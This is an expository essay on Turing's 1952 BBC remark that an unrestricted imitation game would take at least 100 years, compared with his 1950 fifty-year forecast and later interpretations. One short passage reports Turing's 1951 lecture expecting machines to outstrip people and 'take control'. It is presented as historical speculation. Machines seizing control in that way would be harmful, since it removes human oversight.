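# Turing's 1952 forecast of at least 100 years to an unrestricted imitation game

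## The 1952 broadcast and what Turing said in it

In a BBC discussion recorded on 10 January 1952 and broadcast four days later, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) said that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance in his imitation game with no questions barred. That would be 2052 at the earliest. In the game, now usually called the Turing test, a questioner who sees only typed answers tries to tell a machine from a human. Turing had helped to found the theory of computing in 1936, and by 1952 he was working at Manchester with one of Britain's first electronic computers. Fifteen months earlier, he had predicted in print that a machine would do well in a five-minute game in about fifty years, and readers of Turing disagree over whether he had changed his mind.

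### The game in its first form

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first described the game with three human players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C). The interrogator sits in another room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and questions them to find out which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make the interrogator get it wrong, and B tries to help. The answers are typed, preferably by teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't judge by voice or appearance. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took A's part. He offered this as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

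The paper is less consistent than that outline. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, found four pairings in it: a man with a woman, a machine with a woman, a machine with another machine, and a machine with a man. The usual modern form pairs a machine with a human of either sex, called the human witness. If the interrogator questions the two side by side and must choose between them, this is now called the three-party game.

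The conversation can be about anything. In one that Turing invented, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of Shakespeare's sonnet. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. A machine that could sustain such a conversation would be doing much more than looking up facts.

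The machine would also be at a disadvantage because it would have to imitate a human. Turing (1950) granted that critics might find the odds weighted too heavily against the machine, since a man pretending to be a machine would also do badly. His slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. A machine might therefore think in its own way and still lose. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well anyway.

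### The four speakers

The 1952 programme was titled "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?" Its producer, T. S. Gregory, was a former Methodist minister who had become a Roman Catholic. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, credits Gregory's interest in philosophy and theology for the surprising number of talks about computers on the Third Programme, the BBC's radio service for serious music, literature and discussion.

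Richard Braithwaite, a philosopher and Fellow of King's College, Cambridge, chaired the discussion. He opened by saying that the question might seem too absurd to discuss, then left it unsettled, mostly asking the others to explain their views. According to the BBC listing for the repeat, the other three were at the University of Manchester, Max Newman and Turing in mathematics and Sir Geoffrey Jefferson in neurosurgery.

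Jefferson, the sceptic in the discussion, had attacked the idea of thinking machines in a public lecture in June 1949, and Turing had replied to him in the 1950 paper. On the air, Jefferson asked where a machine's emotions, appetites and worries about paying taxes would come from. He could not see how a machine could tell Newman or Turing that it disliked the program they had just put into it. Newman answered that if he wrote a routine to produce those words, Jefferson would dismiss it as a childish trick, and that it was hard to pin down what Jefferson did want. Jefferson replied that the machine should reject a problem because the problem offended it.

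Newman had taught Turing at Cambridge, worked on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the war, as Turing had, and largely initiated the Manchester computer project. Turing's mother, Sara, recalled in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter in the centenary edition of her memoir, that Newman gave her son "some mild support" while Alan bore the brunt of the objections. "Mild" is about right, since Newman defended the possibility of machine thought but also kept returning the discussion from hypothetical future machines to existing ones. In his defence he used the mosaics of Ravenna as a comparison: a viewer with binoculars sees only coloured stones and cement, and might deny that there are any pictures.

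Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, counted fifteen contributions to the discussion from Turing, sixteen each from Jefferson and Newman, and thirteen from Braithwaite. He describes Newman and Braithwaite as referees between Turing and Jefferson, whose positions had been far apart since 1949. Turing does not seem to have enjoyed the discussion much. Soon afterwards, he called Jefferson "rather disappointing" in a letter to his friend Norman Routledge.

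### The rules of 1952

Early in the programme, Jefferson asked Turing whether he had a mechanical definition of thinking. Turing did not want to give one, and said that if he had to, he could offer little more than "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He proposed a test instead. To avoid begging the question of whether machines that passed it could think, he suggested calling them "Grade A" machines.

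The machine has to pretend to be a man by answering questions. It stays in a faraway room, because seeing it would make the judging too easy, and sends back typewritten answers. This setup is close to the 1950 game. The first change is that Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury, and the machine passes only if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jurors. He did not specify the proportion or the size of the jury.

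Turing said the jurors "should not be expert about machines". Gonçalves notes that the interrogator in the 1950 paper was "average", so the rule makes explicit what the paper already implied. Turing gave no reason for it on the air. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) offers a historical reading in which he was teasing critics who felt sure that humans were superior to everything else in nature, since their confidence looks less secure if an ordinary person cannot pick out the machine in a blind test. The rule may also have a practical purpose, because an engineer who knew how a particular machine worked could identify it by some quirk of its construction, which would reveal little about how well it conversed.

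Braithwaite asked whether the jury's questions would have to be sums, or whether he could ask the machine what it had had for breakfast. "Oh yes, anything," Turing said. He added that the questions need not even be real questions, any more than a barrister's are. For example, a juror could put it to the machine that it was only pretending to be a man.

Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", such as pausing before answering or making the odd spelling mistake. It could not smudge the paper, since nobody can send a smudge by telegraph. Allowing tricks is somewhat at odds with Gonçalves's view that a machine specially prepared for the game would not be a valid player, and that nobody has therefore ever seen a practical Turing test. He cites a lecture of about 1951 in which Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences to build it up into an intended form would be "a gross form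 of cheating". The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because a machine could pick up both pausing and misspelling in the course of learning. Still, someone who objected to all coaching is unlikely to have spoken so freely of tricks.

Finally, each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and on some of those occasions the respondent is a man. Turing wanted to prevent jurors from declaring everything a machine without proper thought. The rule is necessary because the jurors meet their respondents one at a time, in what researchers now call a two-party game. In the three-party game, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two respondents is a machine and can compare their answers. A juror in the 1952 game has no second respondent for comparison and doesn't know how many of the respondents are machines. A juror who fears being fooled can call every doubtful case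 a machine, which will catch more machines but also misidentify a few men. Turing's condition for passing counts only the jurors whom the machine fools, so a suspicious jury would make the test harder than the original three-party game.

Turing did not say in 1952 how long an interview should last, though his 1950 forecast had specified five minutes of questioning. The closest his 1952 rules come to setting a time is allowing the machine to wait a bit before it replies.

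### The hundred-year remark

Turing ended his description of the test by saying that he took no side, for the moment, on whether any machine could pass it. He was only proposing this as the question to discuss.

Newman then said that he would like to attend the match between man and machine, and perhaps help write the questions. But he supposed, half asking, that it was a long way off, "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred?"

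"Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," Turing replied.

That is the whole exchange, and most of the description in it is Newman's. He supplied the phrase "no questions barred" and the standard of standing "any chance", which seems low because a machine can have a chance in a game it usually loses. Turing gave the number as a minimum, with the words "at least", and as an opinion, with "I should say". Neither man mentioned a time limit. The game Newman had in mind is sometimes called the unrestricted game, but that label came after the broadcast.

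It is harder to tell from the transcript what Newman meant by adding that no questions would be barred. Turing had just told Braithwaite that the jury could ask anything, so Newman may only have been repeating the rule. But Newman was also imagining himself writing some of the questions, and as the man behind the Manchester computer project he was the sort of expert Turing's rules kept off the jury. Writing questions for the jury is different from sitting on it, and Turing did not object. If Turing's estimate was for a machine that could handle Newman's questions, he had in mind a harder test than sums and questions about breakfast.

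Nobody asked Turing for his reasons. Jefferson next asked Newman how well existing machines would do on the test and what they could do now. Newman said that they were best at mathematical computing, but could also solve a chess problem or find a train from London to Manchester by trying every entry in the timetable. He understood the test to mean that one may not go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, but must "abide by the scoring on correct answers, found reasonably quickly". Turing had said nothing about correct answers. A machine passes his test by being taken for a man, so giving the right answer to a long sum at once would count against it.

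The discussion then turned to whether machines can learn, and the hundred years did not come up again. Jefferson soon spoke as though he had not heard the figure. He told Turing that he made it sound fairly easy to build a machine that reacted like a man, and complained that people since the time of Descartes had been promising an artificial man in a few years, "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50". Gonçalves suggests that Jefferson may have been thinking of the fifty-year forecast in Turing's paper. If so, Jefferson was still arguing against that forecast, though he had more reason than anyone else in the studio to welcome the longer one.

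Two later passages show what Turing thought stood in the way. One concerns storage capacity. Turing said the existing machine could store half a million digits, and he was willing to count each digit as equivalent to a nerve cell. Jefferson estimated that the brain has at least ten thousand million cells, so matching it would take at least 20,000 such machines. Jefferson insisted that size was not the only problem, because so large a machine would have "too much logic" and its parts would need a different design. Turing disagreed, saying, "It really is the size that matters in this case." He said that if any machine could do a job, the existing one could do it too, given enough extra storage.

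The other passage comes near the end, when Newman complained that talk of what a machine could do left out the time it would take. He said it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that made the Manchester machine analyse every possible variation of a game of chess and find the best move, but the routine would then run for thousands of millions of years. He argued that solving a problem has to mean solving it within a reasonable time. Turing agreed in his last contribution to the programme, saying that to his mind the time factor was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty".

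This passage concerns how long a computation runs, so it does not supply the missing limit on how long a jury may ask questions. It has become important in a separate argument, though. Critics have imagined a machine that stores a table of every possible conversation and looks up each reply. They say it would pass the test without thinking. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, points to this exchange in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper as a hint of how Turing might have answered, which is that such a table is possible in principle, but no real machine could store it and search it in time. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, argues along the same lines in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Newman had said "thousands of millions of years" about chess, and Proudfoot applies it to searching through conversations.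 The argument probably carries over, since there are a great many possible conversations.

In the discussion, neither Turing nor Newman connected the time factor with the hundred years, though Turing may well have had such difficulties in mind when he gave the figure.

### The script and its history

The programme first aired at 9:35 pm on Monday 14 January, ran for nearly 45 minutes, and was repeated on 23 January. According to IEEE Spectrum, the BBC estimated the audience at about 100,000, and 54 per cent of the listeners it polled gave the broadcast an A or A+. One listener called it "a pure gem", while another was sad to hear learned men wasting three-quarters of an hour.

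No recording survives, so the wording of the remark comes from written records. The Turing Archive's *AMT/B/6* entry describes two copies of an undated typescript, held at King's College, Cambridge. On one, Turing's mother noted that the BBC had consented to the script being sent, and the other has a request to return it to Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy. The typescript also carries a warning that the BBC's Talks Department had not checked it against the script "as broadcast".

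The four speakers read from prepared comments, as was normal at the time, but all of them departed from the original script before the programme went out, Turing most of all. The BBC Written Archives Centre holds the final version. Proudfoot, who has studied the scripts, reports that Turing's largest change was to his discussion of analogy, and quotes him as saying that an analogy can "ring the bell" in the brain. The corresponding passage in the King's typescript, where he likens a double negative to crossing a road and then crossing back, does not contain that phrase. The typescript of that passage, at least, seems to be earlier than the version listeners heard.

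The typescript's wording of the hundred-year remark looks more reliable. Proudfoot's article in IEEE Spectrum quotes Turing as saying "at least 100 years" and Newman as saying "no questions barred", and both quotations match the typescript exactly. But she prints only those fragments, doesn't say which script they come from, and describes only the largest of Turing's changes. The surrounding words may therefore have differed slightly, though a different number is unlikely.

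Turing was reading from a script, so the remark deserves more weight than a quip, even though it sounds offhand on the page. He had revised his part more heavily than anyone else and could have cut or softened the figure, but apparently let it stand. This does not mean that he had worked it out, and he gave no calculation for it, then or later in the programme.

Andrew Hodges discussed the broadcast in his biography of Turing, but the text, including the hundred-year remark, did not appear in print until 1999, when Copeland published it with a lecture and the 1951 radio talk. The paper with the fifty-year forecast had by then been in print for almost half a century. The 1992 volume of Turing's collected works that should have included the broadcast contains neither of his broadcasts, as Jones points out.

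## Turing's forecasts of 1950 and 1951

In one sentence of his 1950 paper, Turing wrote that he believed it would be possible in about fifty years to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game well. He meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He defended publishing this belief on the grounds that conjectures suggest useful lines of research and do no harm as long as readers can tell them from proved facts.

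### The terms of the fifty-year forecast

Fifty years from October 1950 is 2000, and later in the paper Turing speaks of waiting for the end of the century. He said only that such a program would be possible by then, not that somebody would have written one.

In the three-party game, a wrong decision means taking the machine for the human, so a forecast that interrogators will be right at most 70 per cent of the time means that they will make this mistake in at least 30 per cent of games. A machine could therefore fulfil the forecast while being correctly identified in 70 per cent of games. Interrogators who guessed at random would be wrong 50 per cent of the time.

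The figure is for an average interrogator, so the machine might hardly ever fool some people. Five minutes is also short. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the respondent takes about thirty seconds, a tenth of that time, to add two five-digit numbers. The interrogator also has a second respondent to question, and Turing did not say whether the five minutes covered both.

Turing defined storage capacity as the logarithm to base two of the number of states a machine can be in, that is, in bits. A wheel that can stop in three positions has a capacity of about 1.6, and the Manchester machine of 1950 had about 165,000. The forecast was for 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, credits Turing with foreseeing a gigabyte, which is eight times too much. Turing's forecast of storage capacity was close. According to *Variations of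 the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009), personal computers with about as much memory as he forecast were common by around 2000.

The paper's main question is whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" when a machine plays as when a man imitates a woman. The standard is therefore the men's success rate, not any of these numbers. A machine that fooled interrogators in 30 per cent of games would fulfil the forecast, but it would do worse than the men if they succeeded in 40 per cent of games and better if they succeeded in only 20 per cent. Hodges dismissed the game between a man and a woman as a "red herring", but Copeland argues in his introduction to Turing's paper that it is part of the procedure for scoring the test.

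Later writers have often confused the forecast with the test. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, several accounts treat the 70 per cent and the five minutes as rules for scoring, while others say that the machine must do better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the length of the game as adjustable settings, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. Turing's 1950 paper supports this reading. He considered the suggestion that the experiment be tried at once with existing computers, and replied that he was asking whether there were "imaginable computers which would do well", a question with no deadline.

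### The forecast about how people would speak

Turing also believed that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

This forecast does not involve an interrogator or a score. Checking it would take something like an opinion poll, which is odd because the paper opens by calling it absurd to look to a Gallup poll for the answer to whether machines can think.

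Gonçalves reads the prediction about people speaking of thinking machines as a restatement of the fifty-year forecast in ordinary language, and the 30 per cent as a rough number for life in a culture that accepts such machines. But either prediction could come true without the other, even though they share a date and appear almost side by side. People might come to speak of machines as thinking when no machine could fool anyone for five minutes, or a machine might fool most interrogators while educated people still denied that it thought.

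In 1951 a speaker who said that machines could think could expect to be contradicted. After Turing's radio talk that May, Martin Armstrong wrote in *The Listener*, a BBC weekly, that the idea of a thinking machine seemed to him to rest on "a misuse of words". Jones looked for reviews of all five talks in the series and found only this one.

### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing returned to his forecast for the end of the century in the paper's last section, "Learning Machines". He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until then and doing the experiment. He then estimated the size of the job.

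| | Storage (bits) | Compared with the Manchester machine |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester machine, 1950 | about 165,000 | 1 |
| Practicable with the techniques of 1950 | 10⁷ | 60 times |
| Enough to play the game | 10⁹ | 6,000 times |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10⁹ | 12,000 times |
| Human brain | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ | 60,000 to 6,000 million times |

The brain figures are the range of estimates Turing quoted, and he inclined to the lower ones. He thought that people used only a very small fraction of this capacity for the higher types of thinking and most of it for keeping visual impressions, so he could set the requirement for the game at a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain. He thought 10⁹ should be enough "at any rate against a blind man", a condition that the forecast itself leaves out. A sighted human witness can describe how things look, and a machine with no store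 of visual impressions might have trouble matching those descriptions. Turing did not say how much more storage the machine would need against such a witness.

Turing was not much worried about the engineering. Storage had to grow a hundredfold beyond what was already practicable, and his forecast allowed fifty years for that. Speed probably did not have to grow at all, because the parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster. The remaining task was to decide what to put in the store, so he concluded that the problem was "mainly one of programming".

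Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, one person would need more than 2,700 years to write 10⁹ digits. Sixty people who worked every day for fifty years would write 1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50 digits, or about 1.1 × 10⁹, which is just enough.

This sum shows that the amount of writing was not absurd, but it gives no independent support for the fifty years. Turing seems to have started from the date and the 10⁹ and worked out how many people he would need, which comes to about 55, or sixty in round numbers. With 120 people, the same sum would give 25 years.

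The calculation is also optimistic. With 300 working days a year the total drops to 900 million digits, and Turing made his figure conditional on nothing going into the waste-paper basket. Muggleton suggests that Turing must have known from his work on an earlier computer, the ACE, how much work was thrown away. Maurice Wilkes, who ran the Cambridge computer, told BBC listeners in June 1951 that finding mistakes took up much of the time needed to put a new problem on the machine. A more serious problem is that the sixty people would have to know what to write. Turing himself commented that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

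### The child machine

Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. According to Proudfoot (2017), his guiding principle was to follow the development of human intelligence. Turing supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If that was right, the programmers would have to write only the mechanism, and teaching would fill the sheets.

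Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to correct it instead of waiting for a random one.

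The machine would be taught partly by reward and punishment. A punishment signal would make it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely. Turing pointed out that this method could convey little information, since the pupil could learn no more than the number of signals allowed. He wrote that a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every "no", would be very sore by the end. He therefore wanted the teacher to give orders in some symbolic language as well, and he considered building a complete system of logic into the machine. Muggleton thinks Turing recommended this mixture of learning and built-in logic, but the paper is less definite, since Turing wrote that opinions might vary about how complex the child machine should be.

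As a first approximation, Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. If that means one teacher for twenty years, it is far less than the 3,000 years of labour in the other plan. But only two such upbringings would fit one after the other in fifty years. To try more than two, experimenters would have to teach several machines at once or give up on the bad ones early. Turing had already experimented with a child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to be a real success.

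### The radio talk of May 1951

Turing (1951) repeated the end-of-century date in his radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*. The BBC broadcast it on 15 May 1951, as the third of five talks on computers, and again on 3 July. According to his mother, Turing did not listen to the first broadcast but did "pluck up courage" to listen to the second.

Turing thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer questions so well that people would find it "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was replying. He imagined something like a viva voce (an oral examination), but with typed questions and answers. Jones quotes the same words from a transcript BBC staff made from the recording, so this is what listeners heard.

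In 1951 Turing kept the date from his 1950 forecast but left out the 70 per cent, the five minutes and the average interrogator. There also seems to be only one respondent, as in the two-party game. "Extremely difficult to guess" sounds like a higher standard, because an interrogator who is right seven times in ten isn't finding it extremely difficult. Taken literally, the phrase would put the misidentification rate close to 50 per cent. But Turing had only about twenty minutes, and most of his audience had not read the paper, so he may just have been putting the old forecast into simpler words.

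In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing described the obstacles much as he had in the 1950 paper. Imitating a brain would take a larger computer, though not a more complicated one, and he thought it would have to be "at least a hundred times" the size of the Manchester computer. Manchester had a new machine by then. Freddie Williams, an engineer who had helped to devise its memory, gave a talk in the same series, and Jones quotes him as saying that the store had to hold about half a million digits. A hundred times that is 5 × 10⁷, only a twentieth of the 10⁹ Turing had allowed for the game in 1950. The words "at least" leave room for the larger figure, but he does not seem to have been firmly committed to his storage estimates.

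Turing compared programming a computer to behave like a brain to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while living on a desert island. The writer would not have enough paper and would not know what to put on it. Very little research had been done, but he was "inclined to believe" that someone would find the program, and he expected the work to be much like teaching.

Turing was far vaguer about when machines might think better than people do. He said that if it happened at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years, and he called the prospect "remote but not astronomically remote".

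### The letter to Beatrice Worsley

A few weeks later, Turing was more doubtful in private. Beatrice Worsley, a Canadian doctoral student at Cambridge, had spent some months in Manchester from the autumn of 1950 and corresponded with him afterwards. *Prepare Problems for the Brain to Solve* (Swinton, 2024) quotes a letter in which she told Turing she was still trying to think of a property of the human mind that the imitation game could not duplicate. She suspected it had to do with spontaneity, and mentioned a theory that a neuron could set its own firing threshold.

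A letter from Turing to Worsley of about June 1951, which Gonçalves prints, may be part of the same exchange. Turing told her that the behaviour of neurons would give her no clue to an essential difference between brains and computers. He wrote that a large and fast enough computer could, in principle, calculate random samples of what any mechanism made of neurons would do. He thought the difference was "largely a quantitative matter", but that one would probably need immensely more storage than existing machines had, "and possibly more than we shall ever have". He added that perhaps there would be enough storage, but people "just won't find an appropriate programme".

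By writing "possibly" and "perhaps", Turing admitted that the project might fail but did not predict that it would. He could see a real chance of failure and still be inclined to believe, as he had been in May, that someone would find the program. The letter may also concern a bigger job, since it begins from simulating neurons. The 10⁹ of the 1950 paper was for typed conversation alone, which he thought needed only a small part of what a brain holds. He told Worsley that a successful machine would not be an artificial man but would "just be another species of the thinking genus".

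### What would follow

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, was bolder about what would happen after a success. He gave this lecture in about 1951 on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester whose regular panellists included Newman. In it, Turing questioned the common claim that "you cannot make a machine to think for you".

Turing expected that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He also expected opposition from intellectuals who feared losing their jobs.

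Turing gave no dates for any of this. The lecture implies that machines would overtake people fairly soon after 2000, if a machine that answered questions like a man at the end of the century would count as having begun to think. That would be very early in the thousand years he had allowed on the radio.

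## Whether the two forecasts conflict

Turing gave a date for success in the game three times in fifteen months, and the conditions changed along with the dates.

| | October 1950 | May 1951 | January 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | About fifty years (2000) | End of the century | At least 100 years (2052 or later) |
| Permitted questions | On almost any subject | Not stated | Anything |
| Length of game | Five minutes | Not stated | Not stated |
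| Interrogators | Average | Not stated | A jury, not expert about machines |
| Standard of success | Interrogator right at most 70 per cent of the time | "Extremely difficult to guess" | To "stand any chance" (Newman's words) |

The forecasts of 1950 and 1952 contradict each other if they concern the same game. A machine that interrogators take for the human in 30 per cent of games stands a chance. In 1950 Turing said such a machine would be possible by about 2000, but in 1952 he said there would be none before 2052. Either he was talking about two different games, he changed his mind, or he did not mean the numbers very seriously.

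### Two different games

Proudfoot argues that the two forecasts were about different games. In IEEE Spectrum, she calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000, and offers the hundred-year remark as what he really said. She credits the argument to Copeland. She writes in her Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry that Turing was confident some machine would pass his unrestricted test, but predicted it would take at least 100 years. That confidence must come from his other writings, since he declined to say in the broadcast whether any machine could pass.

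The 1950 forecast allows this reading because it does not mention passing. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot takes the pass mark to be the success rate of men imitating women, and Turing set no date for a machine to reach that rate. He also did not fix the length of the game, so interrogators might go on until they felt sure, as the encyclopedia entry points out.

The length could matter a great deal. Suppose that a machine gives itself away once every ten minutes on average, at random moments, and that an interrogator who has noticed nothing simply guesses which of the two respondents is human. The machine gets through *t* minutes without a slip with probability e^(−t/10), and the interrogator then guesses wrong half the time:

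misidentification rate = ½ × e^(−t/10)

After five minutes the rate is 30 per cent, just enough to fulfil the fifty-year forecast. It falls to 2.5 per cent after half an hour and to about one in 800 after an hour. To reach 30 per cent in an hour-long game, the machine could slip only about once every two hours. Real conversations are messier, but both forecasts could be right if Newman had a long game in mind.

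Nobody in the studio said that Turing had lengthened the interview. The abstract of the published transcript, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), does not include a longer interview in its list of significant changes from 1950.

The other differences between the games do little to reconcile the two forecasts. The 1950 interrogator could already raise almost any subject. Turing ruled out only demands for practical demonstrations, so a respondent could brag about strength or heroism without proving it, and a machine answering by teleprinter in 1952 could not have given demonstrations either. Neither version requires expert judges. The standard even seems lower in 1952, since standing any chance is easier for a machine than winning 30 per cent of games. Proudfoot avoids this difficulty by taking the remark to be about passing the test, but Newman did not use the word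 "pass".

Who writes the questions may be a better reason to think the forecasts concern two different games. Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued that an interrogator could always catch a machine by asking it for enough odd ratings, such as how plausible "Flugly" would be as the surname of a glamorous film star, or how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. People answer from a lifetime of associations that a machine would lack. In their review *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, Copeland and Proudfoot replied that Turing's forecast could come true even if some questions would easily unmask the machine, as long as an average interrogator was unlikely to think of them.

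Awkward questions might well have occurred to Newman, who was hoping to help write the questions. If a game with no questions barred means that the machine must face the most awkward questions anyone can devise, it might have no chance even in five minutes. This reading would explain the longer forecast without any assumption about the game's length, but it relies heavily on a passing remark. It also fits badly with Proudfoot's encyclopedia entry, which holds that Turing's test disallows the tricky questions computer scientists use to unmask chatbots, although Turing announced no such rule.

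The radio talk of May 1951 is harder to explain. In it Turing still predicted success by the end of the century, but by what sounds like a higher standard, with no time limit. Eight months later he said at least 100 years. Copeland and Proudfoot's review leaves out both remarks and treats the 1950 sentence as Turing's only prediction of success in the test. In the talk, Turing may have been shortening the 1950 paper for radio and still had five minutes in mind. But he could just as well have had five minutes in mind in 1952, and then the two forecasts would conflict.

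### A change of mind

Turing may have become more cautious after the paper came out. Archibald Clow, a BBC producer who met him in Manchester in 1950, reported that Turing did not seem keen to talk along the lines of the paper and preferred the "mechanico-factual side". According to IEEE Spectrum, Clow suspected that an unfavourable reaction to the paper had made Turing "excessively cautious".

Hodges (2008), in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, thinks that Turing's ideas themselves changed, and that 1950 marked "the peak of his dogmatism about machine intelligence". Turing said in the 1951 talk, but not in the paper, that a computer can imitate a brain only if the brain's behaviour is in principle predictable by calculation. He mentioned that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied that it was predictable, because of quantum indeterminacy. In 1953–54, Turing told Gandy that he was trying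 to find a new quantum mechanics. Hodges thinks he probably wanted to close this gap in his argument.

Hodges also points to Turing's last paper, published in 1954, which discusses Gödel's theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Turing concluded that mathematicians need "common sense" to interpret their axioms, and this time he did not add that a machine could show as much of it as a person.

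None of this leads to a figure of 100 years. Eddington's objection, if correct, means that a computer might never be able to imitate a brain, and otherwise it gives no reason for delay. Turing raised the objection in the same talk in which he kept to his forecast of the end of the century. Clow's report predates that talk, so whatever caution Clow noticed did not stop Turing from repeating the date on the radio.

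The best evidence that Turing changed his mind is his letter to Worsley of about June 1951, in which he doubted whether anyone would ever have enough storage or find the right program. He wrote it after the talk and before the discussion, and the practical obstacles it raises could plausibly add decades to a forecast. But his lecture to the '51 Society, from about the same time, is bolder than anything in the 1950 paper. Inferring a steady decline in his confidence from a private letter and a public lecture would be rash, because they were meant for different audiences.

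There is also little sign of new work that would have led Turing to double his estimate. In June 1953 he declined an invitation to write for a book on automata, explaining that he had spent the previous two years on the mathematics of morphogenesis, the process by which living things take shape. In the letter, which Gonçalves quotes, he said he expected to return to cybernetics "very shortly". His main interest had therefore moved to biology about six months before the broadcast. He could have become less optimistic as his interest shifted, but he did not say so.

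Turing also did not object or withdraw the earlier forecast when Jefferson complained about "maybe 50" years. Hodges moves from the 1951 talk to the work of 1953–54 without mentioning the hundred-year remark, although it would have been the most obvious evidence for the shift he describes.

### Numbers for effect

Gonçalves argues that the 1950 game was a thought experiment. The physicist Ernst Mach described the basic method of thought experiments as varying the conditions of an imagined case, continuously if possible. His example was a stone that falls to the ground. If the stone is raised higher, it still falls, and we would not expect that to change suddenly at any height, even at the distance of the Moon. Gonçalves thinks Turing varied his players in the same way. A man can imitate a woman and one machine can imitate another, so the reader begins to wonder why a machine should not imitate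 a man.

Turing's exact numbers may matter little, and Gonçalves calls the 30 per cent figure rhetoric. He also quotes Gandy, who said that Turing had intended the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda". Gandy remembered Turing reading passages aloud, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle. In HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend*, Hodges similarly says that Turing was in a way "making a drama out of it".

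Gonçalves finds further support in the phrase "recitations tending to produce belief", which comes just before Turing's sentence about waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment. However, Turing applied that phrase to the two preceding paragraphs, in which he compared the mind to an atomic pile and to the skins of an onion. He contrasted these comparisons with the experiment, which he said would give the "only really satisfactory support" for his view. It is hard to see why he would have written this about an experiment he did not expect anyone to do.

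Turing had already tried something like an imitation game. In a 1948 report, he described a game in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person working through a chess program by hand, and has to tell which it is. As Proudfoot notes, Turing called this a rather idealised form of an experiment he had "actually done".

Propaganda can contain a sincere forecast. Turing wanted to change people's minds, and one way to do that was to tell them what he expected to happen. Christopher Holme, the BBC executive who overruled Clow's doubts about putting Turing on the air, thought Turing did no more in the paper than declare his faith in what could be achieved in practice in the immediate future. The paper does more than that, but Holme's view shows that at least one early reader took the forecast as sincere.

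There is a stronger case against taking the hundred-year figure seriously than the fifty-year one. Turing supported the fifty-year forecast with a storage estimate and a rough calculation of the labour required, even if he chose the date first. He gave no such support for the hundred-year forecast, only the words "I should say". Gonçalves could have used this contrast, but he cites the broadcast for its rule about expert jurors and does not discuss the hundred-year remark.

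### How firmly the texts decide it

The explanation that the forecasts concern two different games fits the texts slightly better than the others. Turing could then have meant both statements, if Newman's game was longer than five minutes or had harder questions than an average person would ask. Either would be natural in a "match" that a mathematician hoped to attend and write questions for. But neither is in the transcript, and a change of mind in the second half of 1951 would explain the radio talk better. Another letter from those months could settle which explanation is right.

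Proudfoot has a stronger case when she denies that the 1950 paper predicts a pass by 2000. The wording of the forecast alone shows this, without evidence from the broadcast. The 1951 talk comes closer to predicting a pass, but it sets no pass mark either.

### What later writers made of the forecasts

Later writers soon began to omit the conditions. In 1956 John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote that Turing had speculated that computers could be programmed to satisfy his test "within a few decades". They left out the five minutes and the 70 per cent, and their phrase suggests a somewhat shorter period than fifty years. Gonçalves quotes the passage as evidence of Turing's influence. The text of the broadcast was not yet in print when they wrote.

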